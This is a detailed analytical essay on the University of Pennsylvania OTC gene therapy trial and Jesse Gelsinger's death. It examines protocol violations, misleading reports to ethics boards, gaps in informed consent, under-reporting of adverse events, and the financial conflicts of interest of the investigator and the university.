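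Wilson argued that the test was optional because the protocol referred to immunology tests "such as" this one. He also argued that the team lacked the money and staff to perform it. The FDA pointed to another passage in versions 3 and 4 of the protocol, which stated that the team would take blood for the test 56 days before the infusion. If the team could not do the test, it could have removed the test from the protocol and let the reviewers decide whether the trial was acceptable without it.

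### Gelsinger's ammonia level

The FDA blacked out the subjects' identities in its letters, but the remaining details point to Gelsinger. One charge concerns a man enrolled second in the sixth cohort, which was Gelsinger's place in the trial. Another concerns a man whose ammonia level was too high before the infusion. In 2009, Wilson described that allegation as a claim that Gelsinger had been ineligible.

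The FDA's letters give Gelsinger's ammonia readings as 114 micromoles per liter three days before the infusion and 91 the day before. Both were above the loosened limit of 70, the first by more than 60 percent, so the unreported change to the criterion does not explain how he was admitted to the trial. The trial's metabolic test, which gives the subject a labeled form of ammonia, doesn't explain the readings either, because the team took both measurements before that test, according to the FDA.

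Raper told the NIH meeting that Gelsinger had met all the criteria when he enrolled. His ammonia was higher when he was due to be dosed, and the team treated him with drugs that remove ammonia before giving the vector. Wilson argued in defense that ammonia varies widely in people with OTC deficiency. He wrote that several readings before and just after the infusion had fluctuated around the threshold, and that the clinicians judged the variation medically unimportant. He also said that the protocol did not specify when a subject's ammonia had to be below 70.

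The point about timing is true of the protocol in force in 1999, but not of the first two versions, which required ammonia below 50 "at the time of the study". The team dropped those words when it raised the limit to 70. The later protocol still required ammonia tests three days and one day before the infusion, and it is hard to see why if a high result could not exclude anyone. The FDA argued that the latest readings mattered most, because a patient's condition can change suddenly.

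The clinicians may have been right that Gelsinger's readings were normal for him. If so, they could have asked the FDA and the IRBs to approve a criterion that allowed for clinical judgment. Wilson conceded that the protocol did not allow for it, and said this gave credence to the FDA's concerns.

Penn also argued that no evidence linked Gelsinger's ammonia level to his death, and pointed out that the FDA had never claimed a link. But whether the team followed its own protocol in enrolling him does not depend on whether enforcing the ammonia limit would have saved him. Entry criteria have to protect participants before anyone knows what might go wrong, and this one was meant to keep people with unstable metabolism away from a vector that could injure the liver.

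According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn denies major lapses in gene study* (2000), the institute said it had evaluated and documented each subject's eligibility before treatment. But the FDA found one subject whose only ammonia tests before the infusion were 15 and 13 days old, and another whose only test was 19 days old. In its 2000 letter, the FDA also said the institute had no original laboratory record of one subject's ammonia screening. Someone outside the team who checked the latest results against the protocol before each infusion could have caught these lapses and Gelsinger's ammonia reading of 91.

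### The rule that men came third

The order in which the team treated men and women was another safeguard. In a phone call with Wilson on December 13, 1996, the FDA asked for no more than one man in each cohort, always as the third subject, because it thought men's condition might be more fragile than women's. Two women would therefore receive each new dose before a man did.

Four days later, Wilson recorded the request in a memo to the team. He said he would add it to the protocol and consent documents as soon as possible and send them to the FDA and both IRBs. But the FDA's letters cite the phone call and the memo, not a clause in the protocol, as the basis for the rule.

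Gelsinger was the second subject in his cohort, so only one woman had received the top dose before him. Raper told the NIH meeting that, starting with the fifth cohort, the team had asked for and received permission to enroll a man second. Eggerman said instead that the team had contacted the FDA about the fifth cohort but had not asked again for the sixth.

The two accounts agree about the fifth cohort but differ over whether that permission applied to later cohorts. The investigators may have honestly understood it as a standing change, while the FDA thought it had made a single exception. A written amendment would have shown which understanding was right and given the IRBs a chance to consider the change. Penn said that nothing in Gelsinger's medical chart connected his sex to his death. But enrolling him second removed a precaution at the trial's highest dose, just after the first subject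 at that dose had reacted severely.

After the death, Penn's president appointed an outside panel, which read both the FDA's findings and the university's replies. According to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Report of Independent Panel* (2000), the panel declined to arbitrate between them and suggested that Penn set up a separate group of regulatory experts if it wanted a point-by-point analysis. The government's case against the investigators ended in a settlement without an admission of wrongdoing. In 2009, Wilson wrote that a number of the allegations had merit and called the level of noncompliance "inexcusable".

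## What the reviewers were told once dosing began

After each infusion, the hospital ward and laboratories passed information about the subject to the trial team, which then reported to the two IRBs, the FDA and prospective volunteers. The team never collected some information. For example, one subject went home with a Grade III rise in a liver enzyme called GGT, and the team ordered none of the four follow-up tests that would have shown whether the level returned to normal. The FDA described this case in its 2000 letter and also found that results from other completed laboratory tests were missing from the subjects' files. Most of those results turned up after the inspection.

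The more damaging omissions came when the team summarized its results for outsiders.

### Three reports to Penn's ethics board

Each August, the team sent Penn's IRB a progress report and asked it to re-approve the trial. The first report, dated August 11, 1997, covered the three subjects who had received the lowest dose. A form asked for the total number of subjects with adverse effects, and the team entered 0, although all three had had Grade I or Grade II reactions. In the cover letter, the team described a mild anemia in the first subject and blamed it on the amount of blood drawn for tests. The team wrote that it had since halved that amount and that the next two subjects "did not develop anemia", but both had developed it.

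These reactions were mild, and an accurate report would probably not have stopped the trial. But without one, the board lacked the baseline it needed to judge later cohorts. An attentive reader might have noticed a problem, because the letter described anemia in one subject while the form reported zero subjects with adverse effects.

The second report, dated August 14, 1998, covered the first ten subjects. Seven weeks earlier, the tenth subject's liver enzymes had reached 5.5 and 7.9 times the upper limit of normal. The team left this out and wrote that there had been "no significant treatment-related or procedure-related toxicities", although the protocol classed every Grade III toxicity as significant. The team also wrote that 55.5 percent of participants had enzyme rises of less than 1.5 times the limit within six days of the infusion. The FDA objected that this implied nobody had gone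 higher, and listed five sets of higher readings.

The error may have arisen because the team wrote the sentence when it had results from only nine people and reused it without adding the tenth. Five subjects out of nine is 55.5 percent, and no whole number out of ten gives that figure. The sentence was misleading even for those nine, whose readings had gone as high as 3.7 times the limit.

The report's table of adverse events covered only the first 48 hours after each infusion, which was too short to show liver damage. In the animal studies, as Wilson later wrote, the main toxicity was a hepatitis that appeared about a week after dosing. The tenth subject's reaction reached Grade III by the fourth day, but the table recorded it as Grade II. Another subject's enzymes were high on the seventh and eighth days, too late to appear in either the table or the letter's six-day figure. A board member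 who knew about the animal results could have asked about the condition of the subjects' livers after a week.

The team sent its third report to the board on August 9, 1999, five weeks before Gelsinger's infusion. It had treated six more people, all of whom had Grade III toxicities by the FDA's count. In the cover letter, the team wrote, "No serious adverse effects have occurred as a result of this study," which may have been true in the regulatory sense of "serious". But the team also again denied any "significant" toxicity and added that "all participants have remained well". In the attached table, it recorded a Grade III liver enzyme rise and a Grade III fever as Grade II, and it left out one subject's low platelets and another's anemia.

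### Corrections a year late

Wilson answered the FDA's charges by pointing out that the team had sent Penn's IRB the correct data in later annual reports. By then more people had received the vector, at higher doses.

| Report containing the error | When the board received the correction | Subjects added in the meantime | Rise in dose in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1997 | August 1998 | 7 | 30-fold |
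| August 1998 | August 1999 | 6 | About 3-fold |
| August 1999 | Not before the trial ended | 2 | About 3-fold |

Each year the board had to decide whether the dose should keep rising and whether one report a year was enough. If it had known of the severe liver reaction in August 1998, it could have asked for a report after every subject. It would then have learned, before anyone received a higher dose, that the next three people at that dose reacted in the same way. The board didn't receive the correct figures until a year later, when it was too late to do this.

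The corrections were also easy to miss. The team put them in the body of the later reports, whose cover letters still denied any significant toxicity. Penn's boards had little time to read closely. According to Steinbrook's history, the university had more than 3,900 active studies on people in 2000. Wilson counted four boards with a staff of five in 1999, which works out to nearly 800 studies for each member of staff.

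The FDA accused Wilson of deliberately violating its rules, while he wrote that his team "never intended to misrepresent or withhold information". Nearly all the errors the FDA listed made the trial look safer than it was. That is weak evidence of intent, because the agency was looking for violations and had little reason to list mistakes that exaggerated the harm. Overworked staff who reused old text could have produced much of the pattern, though the board was equally misinformed whether or not the errors were deliberate.

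The other IRB, at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, received a letter with some of the same reassuring language, apparently written four days after the severe liver reading. The FDA knew about that reading and had requested an extra subject because of it, but the team told neither IRB about the extra subject. If the FDA had copied its correspondence to the IRBs, they would have learned of the reaction a year earlier.

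### The monkey study of October 1998

On October 27, 1998, researchers at Wilson's institute infused a rhesus monkey, coded AH4T, with the third-generation vector, the type used in the human trial. Within two days it had symptoms of disseminated intravascular coagulation (DIC). In this disorder, small clots form throughout the bloodstream and use up the platelets and proteins that normally stop bleeding. The monkey survived. Two others, given first- and second-generation vectors, developed severe DIC, and the researchers euthanized them within five days.

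The experiment belonged to a separate cancer project. Summarizing the institute's defense, The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab* reports that all three animals received about 17 times the highest dose planned for people in the OTC trial. The institute described AH4T as only mildly ill. Wilson later specified that the animal had some temporary laboratory abnormalities and small skin hemorrhages caused by low platelets. These findings are compatible with the FDA's description, since low platelets are a usual sign of DIC.

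The OTC team discussed the results and decided they added nothing to what the RAC and the FDA already knew. Monkeys had already died at this dose in the studies submitted with the original application, and the animal given the newer vector had lived. The institute's quality assurance group recommended putting the results in a later annual report to the FDA. The team dosed another subject on November 17, three weeks after the monkey's infusion, and one more about four months later. The FDA received that report on October 27, 1999, a year to the day after AH4T's infusion and nearly six weeks after Gelsinger died.

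The team could reasonably argue that the study's results favored its vector, but not that they were already known. The reviewers had accepted the trial's top dose partly because newer vectors were supposed to be safer, and now a monkey had died after receiving the second-generation one. The third-generation vector had done better, but it still disturbed clotting in the one monkey that received it. A single animal is weak evidence of how much safer a vector is, which was a reason to let someone outside the team look at the result.

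The monkey result also concerned a danger the team was already watching for. After platelets fell in one of the early cohorts, the investigators had added DIC tests to the monitoring of every later subject. Gelsinger developed DIC after his infusion. He received a seventeenth of the monkeys' dose, so their result could not have predicted this, but the FDA might have asked whether the falling platelets in people were a milder form of what had happened to the animals.

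Wilson later concluded that investigators should promptly report any data that could conceivably affect a trial: "If you think about reporting it, then do so!" He also blamed the way the group made decisions. Everyone involved attended the team meetings and could hear the reasoning, but he thought this had shifted responsibility to the group and left a "sense of diminished individual accountability". He wrote that the decision had been his as sponsor, whatever the others thought.

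His rule would have required the team to send the monkey data to the FDA in 1998. It doesn't rely on the team to judge what is new, which is useful because the people who had designed the vector were poorly placed to judge that. The drawback is that reviewers receive a lot of information that turns out not to matter.

### What the volunteers were told

The consent form mentioned the possibility of death. The first risk it listed was that the virus would inflame the liver, which "could lead to liver toxicity or failure and be life-threatening". It also warned that an immune response might damage the liver and that a transplant might be needed. It put the risk of serious complications, including death, from the liver biopsy at 1 in 10,000. The form stated in bold type that volunteers should not expect any direct benefit.

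What the form lacked was an account of what had happened to the animals and to earlier subjects. The FDA found that the team had never added the following information:

- Monkeys given high doses had developed DIC, which might also occur in people.
- All four subjects in the fourth cohort had had Grade III liver enzyme rises.
- People who had injected drugs, or who took either of two epilepsy drugs, might be at greater risk.
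- Most subjects had chills, nausea and vomiting, and the team routinely gave them more than the Tylenol mentioned in the form to prevent high fevers.
- The vector might alter reproductive cells, and subjects should not donate blood, eggs or sperm.

The FDA had asked in June 1996 that the consent form tell subjects not to donate. On October 7, Wilson confirmed in writing that the form now did so. The agency cleared the trial two weeks later, but none of the consent forms the team sent to the IRBs contained the instruction. In its 2002 letter, the FDA recorded Wilson's acknowledgment that the form should have included it, along with the information on DIC, medical history and common side effects. An FDA reviewer could have caught the omission in 1996 by asking for the form that the IRBs had approved.

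By Wilson's count, six bodies reviewed the protocol and consent form, including a third ethics board and another Penn committee. Their reviews did little to keep the form current, because a reviewer who had not heard about the liver readings or the monkeys could not ask the team to add them.

The team also gave volunteers information in conversation, which no reviewer saw. Jesse's father, Paul Gelsinger, described two such conversations in Bioethics Today's *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*. Three months before the infusion, he asked a principal investigator whether the team had seen any ill effects, and the investigator said it had dealt only with flu-like symptoms. A month later, another investigator told the family by phone that the latest subject had shown a 50 percent improvement in her ability to excrete ammonia. "We totally dropped our guard," Gelsinger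 wrote. He learned after Jesse's death that the trial had not shown the vector to work.

Penn maintained that the investigators had held long meetings with each volunteer and made the risks "absolutely clear", including life-threatening liver damage. Gelsinger partly agreed. He said the risks were "fairly well spelled out" and remembered hearing about immune reactions, liver damage and the biopsy, but he complained that the investigators had played the risks down and had not mentioned the dead animals or the earlier severe reactions. A volunteer who hears that liver failure is possible, and then that 16 people have had nothing worse than flu symptoms, will naturally conclude that the danger is remote.

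Wilson conceded that the team could have done better. He suggested that trials of untested technology might include an independent patient advocate in the consent process. An advocate might have challenged the talk of a 50 percent improvement, but would have needed the laboratory's liver results to correct the statement about flu-like symptoms.

### Under-reporting across gene therapy

The Penn team reported Gelsinger's reaction and death promptly. The NIH then requested safety data from about 70 investigators who used similar methods, and many reports followed. The Gazette noted that investigators had filed 652 of 691 reports of serious adverse events, or 94 percent, late. The NIH later raised the total for adenovirus trials to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*.

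The NIH's rules covered every serious event, whatever its cause, and many of the subjects had advanced cancer or other fatal diseases, so these figures do not mean that gene therapy had secretly injured hundreds of people. Amy Patterson, who directed the NIH office that received the reports, told the Senate that most of the events came from the progress of the disease, from other treatments such as chemotherapy, or from known effects of vectors, such as fever (*Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D*, 2000). Lana Skirboll, the NIH's head of science policy, said in March 2000 that about 4,000 people had taken part in gene therapy trials and that only one death seemed to be a direct result (transcript of the National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *38th Meeting*, 2000).

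Still, the NIH had missed some alarming events. Steinbrook describes a cancer trial at another center that stopped in June 1999 after three of its first six participants died and a seventh became seriously ill. The participants were terminally ill, so the deaths may have had nothing to do with the vector, but it is hard to tell from one small trial. Patterson argued for central reporting because pooled data from many such trials might reveal a pattern that no single team could see.

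Part of the trouble was that investigators had to report to two agencies with different rules.

| | FDA | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Events needing an urgent report | Serious, unexpected and associated with the product | All serious events, whatever the cause |
| Deadline | 7 days if fatal or life-threatening, otherwise 15 | Immediately |
| Public access | Generally none without the sponsor's consent | Yes |
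| Power over the trial | Could stop it | Could withhold research funds |

Some investigators seem to have thought that their duty to report to the NIH ended when the RAC lost its vote on protocols in 1997. Patterson insisted that the duty had never depended on the vote, and that every investigator who registered a trial got a letter explaining it. She was right about the rules, but an NIH working group concluded in *Enhancing the Protection of Human Subjects in Gene Transfer Research* (2000) that researchers had probably taken the loss of the vote as a sign that the committee's advice was unimportant. Researchers may well be less careful about reporting to a committee that can no longer reject their protocols.

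Others reported but marked the information confidential. In one case an investigator asked the NIH and RAC members to keep a death secret, according to BioCentury's *Adverse publicity rattles gene therapy* (1999). At its meeting of September 2 and 3, 1999, ten days before Gelsinger's infusion, the RAC resolved that adverse event reports "shall not be designated as confidential, either in whole or in part".

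Companies had a commercial reason to keep side effects secret, since the news could frighten investors. That secrecy hurt other researchers and their subjects. After Gelsinger's death, a spokesman for the drug maker Schering-Plough said that three liver cancer patients treated in the same way had also had serious side effects, but he would not give details, according to a news article carried by IATP, a policy institute. If those reactions came before Gelsinger's, the Penn team and its reviewers needed to know about them.

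The FDA agreed in late 1999 to pass adverse event reports to the NIH every week. The law made these reports less useful by requiring the NIH to keep anything it learned from the FDA confidential. To publish the details of a case, the NIH had to ask the investigator.

The working group could not agree on a solution. Some members wanted only the FDA to receive the reports, because duplicate rules confused researchers and did little for safety. The majority wanted the NIH to keep receiving them directly, since otherwise nobody could make them public, and wanted experts to interpret the data before publication. Three members wanted every serious event reported electronically at once and the data made public as soon as possible. Lurie (2000), of the advocacy group Public Citizen, thought this argument missed the point and that the FDA should disclose adverse events in all drug trials, not only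 in gene therapy (*Letter in the Washington Post on Death of Jesse Gelsinger in Study*).

The majority had good reason to want interpretation, because many of the late reports described the course of a fatal illness. But neither agency's rules for urgent reports would necessarily have covered the Penn subjects' liver readings, which were severe but not "serious". Those readings were more useful as early warnings in a Phase I trial than a list of deaths among cancer patients.

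### What 151 communications achieved

Wilson had 86 communications with the FDA before the trial went on hold, about five for each of the first 17 subjects, and another 65 afterwards. He offered the total of 151 as evidence of "a very active and productive dialog".

The sponsor's contact with the FDA was productive in some ways, since the agency gave its views after the first two severe liver reactions and before most of the dose increases. The frequency of that contact suggests that the sponsor was not determined to keep the agency uninformed.

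But the 86 communications did not include the monkey results or the final version of the protocol. They also did not show the FDA that the team was sending the IRBs a different account of the same liver reaction. In most of these exchanges the team chose what to report, and the agency could ask only about problems it had reason to suspect. Frequent contact may even have made the agency less suspicious, because it makes a sponsor seem open.

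The FDA also had many other trials to follow. By May 2000 it had 206 active gene therapy applications, and sponsors were sending it more than 900 amendments a year. At a Senate hearing in February 2000, officials said they had not spotted the Penn violations sooner because of staff shortages, according to California Healthline's *GENE THERAPY*. They had relied on written reports from scientists instead of visiting the sites.

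## The financial interests of the investigator and the university

The reviewers relied on information from people who had a financial interest in good results. In 1992, while at the University of Michigan, Wilson helped found Genovo, a company that had rights to his discoveries. Penn recruited him in 1993 and became a Genovo shareholder in 1995.

### Who stood to gain

Genovo had little money until August 1995, when Biogen, a larger biotechnology company, agreed to invest more than $35 million in it over five years. BioCentury's *Tiny Genovo lands Biogen as its partner* (1995) described Genovo as a "one-person startup". Biogen received rights to treatments for cystic fibrosis and an inherited cholesterol disorder, and to as many as 20 other products for diseases of the liver and lung.

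A large part of the money went to Wilson's laboratory. Genovo paid Penn about $21.1 million over five years for his research, or a little over $4 million a year, according to audited accounts that its later buyer, Targeted Genetics, filed in its *Form 8-K/A* (2000). The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Traber out, U. seeking successor* (2000) put Genovo's contribution at 20 percent of the institute's funding. Penn gave Genovo an exclusive license to some of its technology and received shares and a promise of royalties.

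According to Steinbrook, by 1999 Wilson and his immediate family held 30 percent of Genovo and Penn held 3.2 percent. Some current and former employees of the institute and the university also owned shares. The dean of the medical school, who had recruited Wilson, also had patent interests in gene transfer.

The value of Wilson's stake in Genovo during the trial is hard to determine because the company's shares were not publicly traded. Estimates differ widely.

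| Date | Basis of the estimate | Value of Wilson's stake |
|---|---|---|
| When Penn approved the arrangement | Penn's internal papers, which gave the terms of Biogen's investment | $28.5 to $33 million |
| August 1995 | The $3 a share at which Genovo's accounts valued Penn's stock | About $0.9 million |
| August 2000 | Stock he received when Genovo was sold | About $13.5 million |

The first estimate comes from *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger*, an essay by the legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson (2010). The $0.9 million is a rough figure for 30 percent of the million shares Genovo had issued by June 1996, treating ordinary and preferred shares alike. Part of the gap may arise because Biogen was paying for product rights as well as shares.

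The third estimate depends on the date used to value the shares, because Targeted Genetics, a Seattle company, bought Genovo with 6.63 million shares of its own stock. They were worth $67 million just before the announcement, but Seachrist reported that the price rose 34 percent the next day. When the sale closed in September, they were worth $84.5 million, according to BioCentury's *Targeted Genetics completes Genovo acquisition* (2000). The stock later collapsed, and Wilson maintained that he made far less than $13.5 million. He also said he had no part in the decision to sell.

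The gain Wilson could expect in 1998 might have influenced decisions made that year, but the later sale price could not have. Even the lowest estimate of his expected gain is about 90 times the $10,000 holding that federal rules treated as significant.

Wilson first responded to the criticism by arguing that the OTC trial had little to do with Genovo. He said that he and his colleagues had planned it before the company had funding, that Genovo neither sponsored nor directly supported it, and that the disease was too rare to attract investors. The team applied for its NIH grant in March 1994, 17 months before the Biogen deal, which supports his first point. But Steinbrook lists Genovo among the major funders of the research. Both accounts could be true if Genovo's money paid for the laboratory that developed the vectors while the NIH grant paid for the trial.

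The rarity of OTC deficiency is a weaker defense, because investors were interested in a way of getting genes into the liver that could be used for many diseases. Fretwell Wilson quotes Washington Post reporters who wrote that Wilson himself had called OTC deficiency the perfect disease for testing such a system. They also wrote that he had twice told one of them that Genovo had no interest in the OTC experiment, a statement he later attributed to a miscommunication. By 2009, Wilson accepted that a successful trial could have raised Genovo's value by encouraging investors in gene therapy generally.

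### Penn's review in 1995

In December 1994, Penn's Center for Technology Transfer, which handled the university's dealings over inventions, asked the Conflict of Interest Standing Committee to review Wilson's role in Genovo. Much of what is known about this review comes from papers that a whistleblower inside Penn gave to the Gelsinger family's lawyers. The family's lawsuit was settled, and Fretwell Wilson's chapter *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania* (2009) notes that there is no public court record of the mistakes made in the clinical trial.

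At the committee's meeting on February 6, 1995, members worried that Wilson's roles would conflict with his duties to Penn and distort how the medical school allocated its resources. They asked how he could assure the university that his judgment would be sound when his decisions might affect Genovo, Biogen or the value of his own inventions.

The draft minutes, circulated on March 3, also recorded the committee asking how Wilson and the university could "avoid liability for damages if a patient died" from a product they had made or studied. The final minutes, circulated on March 20, left the question out, so anyone who later read only that version would not have known the committee had raised it. The omission may have been innocent, since committees often tidy their minutes and the question was about lawsuits rather than how to prevent a death. But the committee had connected the business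 arrangement to the possible death of a patient four years before Gelsinger died.

The argument continued inside Penn for months. Those who sent comments included the university's associate general counsel, a law professor, and Neal Nathanson, the committee's chairman. Fretwell Wilson found that several people had warned about the size of the stake, and that faculty members had proposed a firewall between James Wilson and the crucial decisions in his trials.

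Penn let Wilson keep his shares on several conditions:

- His stock had to stay below 30 percent of the company and carry no votes.
- He could not be employed by Genovo or sit on its scientific advisory board.
- He had to give up the inventor's share of royalties and equity that he would normally have received through Penn.
- Two committees would oversee his relationship with the company.
- Subjects in the institute's trials had to receive a written notice of the financial interest.

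Wilson called these terms aggressive for the time. Two further provisions only repeated existing rules requiring Penn's IRB to approve research on people and another committee to approve research on animals.

The conditions reduced Wilson's control over Genovo, but nonvoting shares can still gain value. The conditions also allowed him to act as the trial's sponsor. The team kept him away from the subjects and the consent discussions, partly because he had invented some of the technology. But as sponsor he still decided what to report and when, including when the FDA would see the monkey results. A firewall between him and decisions about dosing, stopping the trial and reporting would have covered this.

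Fretwell Wilson points out that Penn could have told James Wilson to sell his shares, or signed the research agreement with Biogen directly and left Genovo out. Steinbrook adds that another institution could have run the trial.

### A university judging its own investigator

Penn stood to gain much more from research payments than from its shares in Genovo. Genovo's accounts listed the shares at $279,000 in 1995, and when the company was sold, Penn was due to receive stock worth about $1.4 million. The research payments came to 15 times that amount. Penn signed the agreement for them on August 11, 1995, six weeks after its vice provost for research wrote to Wilson with the conditions. If the university had made Wilson choose between Genovo and his trials, it might have lost the payments and perhaps Wilson himself.

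A university in this position may still reach the right decision, but it has a financial reason to be lenient that an outside body would not have. Making Wilson sell his shares would have removed his conflict of interest but not Penn's. Penn was also eager for commercial success. In 1998 the managing director of its technology transfer center told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Penn was "looking for some home runs".

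The people on a university's review boards have their own reasons to be lenient. In The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Corporate-funded studies a concern* (2003), Paul Gelsinger described them as "university employees who want to keep their jobs by not creating waves." Joseph Sherwin, who directed Penn's Office of Regulatory Affairs, replied that the review board had no part in approving a study's funding and that a separate committee also examined conflicts of interest. Gelsinger pointed out that those arrangements had existed before his son died.

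Interviews with board members at other institutions give Gelsinger's complaint some support. For *Members of the Same Club*, Klitzman (2011) interviewed 46 IRB chairs, administrators and members at 34 American institutions for about two hours each. One co-chair said that when an investigator came to explain a study, the meeting felt like "a locker room", and wondered whether friendship weakened the board's ability to protect subjects. A junior doctor on another board chose to keep reviewing the work of his own department's faculty after colleagues told him he could step aside.

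Familiarity did not always help the investigator. Board members sometimes competed with the people they reviewed, and one board was tough on a member's own research group even though he tried to defend its work. That member was also useful to the board because he could explain a study that looked strange to everyone else. Klitzman relied on interviews and did not watch the boards decide, so his study cannot show how often personal ties changed a decision.

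The interviews also cast doubt on Sherwin's defense that a second committee was reviewing the financial interests. Several boards learned little from their institution's conflict committee. One interviewee said the committee would send a letter saying it was dealing with a conflict, without explaining how. Another board found out about a major conflict only because it shared an office with the grants department. Board members felt least able to deal with their institution's own interests, for which they often had no guidelines.

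In the Penn trial, too, one committee examined the financial interests while other bodies reviewed the safety reports. A reviewer who had both the shareholding papers and the laboratory results could have looked more closely at any decision by Wilson's team to withhold bad news.

### What subjects learned about the money

The consent form that Gelsinger signed had one sentence about money, on page 11, just above the space for signatures. It stated that Penn, Wilson and Genovo had "a financial interest in a successful outcome" of the research, and that Genovo was a gene therapy company in which Wilson held an interest. According to Steinbrook, few consent forms at the time mentioned money.

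The team did not explain what the interests were or how large they might be. A reader could not have learned from the form that the director's family owned almost a third of the company, or that the company paid his laboratory more than $4 million a year. The team could not have given an exact value for shares in a private company, but Fretwell Wilson suggests it could have given a probable range.

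More detail about the financial interests might not have changed Gelsinger's mind. Fretwell Wilson cites a survey of cancer patients in trials in which fewer than 15 percent said that knowing of a financial tie would have kept them from taking part. In a separate survey of adults with diabetes or asthma, such disclosures made some trust researchers less and others trust them more. But cancer patients may accept a conflict of interest because they need the treatment. Gelsinger did not need this one, so he might have been more cautious.

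Disclosure also leaves the volunteer to judge whether the financial interest has affected the trial, which he is badly placed to do. An 18-year-old who learns that the sponsor owns shares still can't check whether the sponsor has reported earlier subjects' reactions accurately. James Wilson himself later wrote that disclosure was not enough, and cited a suggestion that it may even make bias worse.

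The lawsuit papers revealed a more serious change to the form. Fretwell Wilson found that the version Penn's IRB approved in October 1995 told volunteers that monkeys and mice had died in the animal studies. The investigators included the same passage in a letter to the RAC that November. The form Gelsinger signed in 1999 no longer mentioned the monkey deaths. The IRB had told the researchers not to change the form without permission, but relied on them to comply.

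### Money or prestige

Steinbrook concluded that no evidence linked the financial interests of Wilson or Penn to the death. In December 1999 Wilson denied that the prospect of money had affected any clinical decision. Ten years later he wrote that financial influence can be "insidious and very difficult to rule out", and that he had decided this was true of the OTC trial.

These views are compatible. Steinbrook described what the evidence showed, and Wilson admitted that no evidence could prove his shares had never affected his judgment. Any attempt to prove it would sound defensive.

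The errors in the trial also do not show whether financial interests influenced it. Overwork explains a badly labeled blood sample better than greed does. The team's failure to report severe liver readings and the monkey results helped keep the trial going, which would have benefited an ambitious scientist with no shares as much as it benefited a shareholder.

Wilson said his main motive was to help children with lethal diseases, but he also described academic medicine as a competition for recognition, which brings grants, promotion and tenure. He found it very hard to separate the drive for recognition from the prospect of money. The outside panel that Penn's president appointed after the death saw a similar pressure in the organization itself. It observed in its report in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac that creating an institute for human gene therapy pushed the people in it toward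 clinical research.

Fretwell Wilson concluded that stricter limits on shareholding would not have made the difference in this trial. If Penn had made James Wilson sell his shares, the decisions might have "unfolded precisely as they did". Fretwell Wilson proposed instead that a large financial interest should trigger continuing checks of a trial after its approval. Some universities, including Virginia and Cincinnati, already had such programs. These checks would probably have caught the altered consent form and might have exposed the departures from the protocol before Gelsinger arrived.

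Monitoring is a better answer to the failures at Penn than a ban on shares alone, because a monitor can find a missing liver reading without knowing why someone left it out. But a financial interest is a poor trigger for monitoring if prestige matters as much. As Fretwell Wilson concedes, the rule would not have singled out the trial if Wilson had owned no shares, and Penn would have had to rely on random checks. A trigger based on the danger to subjects would have covered a first test of a new vector in people, whoever owned the company. The monitors would also need some independence from the university, since Penn stood to gain too.

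The outside panel, chaired by William Danforth, a former chancellor of Washington University, said that equity held by an investigator or the university "may be ill advised" even if it had no practical effect, because patients' welfare had to come first. One of its six members, Rochelle Hirschhorn, had reviewed the OTC protocol for the RAC in 1995, so the panel had some connection to the trial's history. But this part of its report is more credible because the panel was advising Penn to give up a source of income.

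Critics of such bans correctly argue that money is only one source of bias. The American Council on Science and Health, for example, pointed in 2008 to influences as varied as political views and age. Those influences do not justify adding a financial incentive. Penn could have ordered Wilson to sell his shares, even though no rule could have stopped him from wanting his colleagues' admiration.

A ban would often exclude the people who understand a new treatment best, because they tend to be its inventors, and inventors usually receive part of the income when their university licenses a patent. Wilson warned that excluding all inventors could slow research. He suggested letting them help with animal studies, trial design and the interpretation of results, while people without a financial interest ran and audited the trial and held final authority over it. Under that arrangement, someone other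 than Wilson would have decided whether to report the monkey results, although his laboratory would still have supplied the animal data.

### The rules since then

Federal rules on conflicts of interest were already in force during the trial. From October 1, 1995, the University of Pennsylvania had to certify in proposals to the NIH and the National Science Foundation that it would eliminate, reduce or manage any conflict before spending the grant. The rules let the university choose among the three, and Penn had chosen to manage the conflict involving Genovo.

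After Gelsinger's death, Penn moved away from giving one person so much control. Its president, Judith Rodin, said in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *External-Committee Recommendations Prompt Changes at IHGT* that the institute had concentrated responsibility and authority in "a single individual" and that Wilson had been overloaded. The university also began a review of its conflict-of-interest rules.

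The resulting policy, the University of Pennsylvania's *Financial Disclosure and Presumptively Prohibited Conflicts for Faculty Participating in Clinical Trials* (2003), barred investigators from a trial if they had a significant financial interest in it, unless the university found "compelling circumstances". Any stake in a private company that sponsored or supported the trial counted as significant. For a public company, the limit was $10,000 or 5 percent ownership. The policy also covered seats on the company's board, payments above $10,000 a year and patents on the product. An investigator who received an exception had to disclose the interest to subjects, to the research staff and in publications.

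This ban would have applied to Wilson. He might have argued that Genovo did not support the OTC trial, but he held patents related to adenoviral vectors, and the policy treated a patent on the tested product as a separate ground for exclusion. The policy was also stricter than his later proposal, because it kept investigators with conflicts of interest from analyzing and interpreting the data.

The policy did much less about Penn's own conflict. It covered investigators, their families and entities they controlled, but not shares the university owned. It also excluded a sponsor's payments to a department or school, so Genovo's millions for the laboratory would not have counted. The conflict committee recommended whether to grant an exception, and the vice provost for research decided. When the policy took effect, the vice provost was Neal Nathanson, who had chaired the committee during the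 1995 review.

Other universities also allowed exceptions. In a survey published in 2004 and cited by Fretwell Wilson, 81 percent of research universities let investigators with significant financial interests take part in human research under compelling circumstances. The federal health department issued guidance that year asking institutions and IRBs to consider whether financial ties could harm subjects, but Steinbrook notes that the guidance had no regulatory force.

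The Public Health Service, the part of the department that includes the NIH, later tightened its binding rules for the research it funds. Institutions had to comply by August 24, 2012, and Penn replaced its 2003 policy that day. The revised rules lowered the usual threshold for a significant interest from $10,000 to $5,000 and treated any equity in a private company as significant. Investigators must disclose these interests to their institution. The institution decides which of them are conflicts, reports those to the funding agency and makes some details public. The rules do not cover shares that the institution itself owns. Penn's later *Conflict of Interest Guidance* on investments in its technology applies to trustees as well as faculty and staff, but the university writes and enforces it itself.

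## Whether better-informed reviewers would have prevented the death

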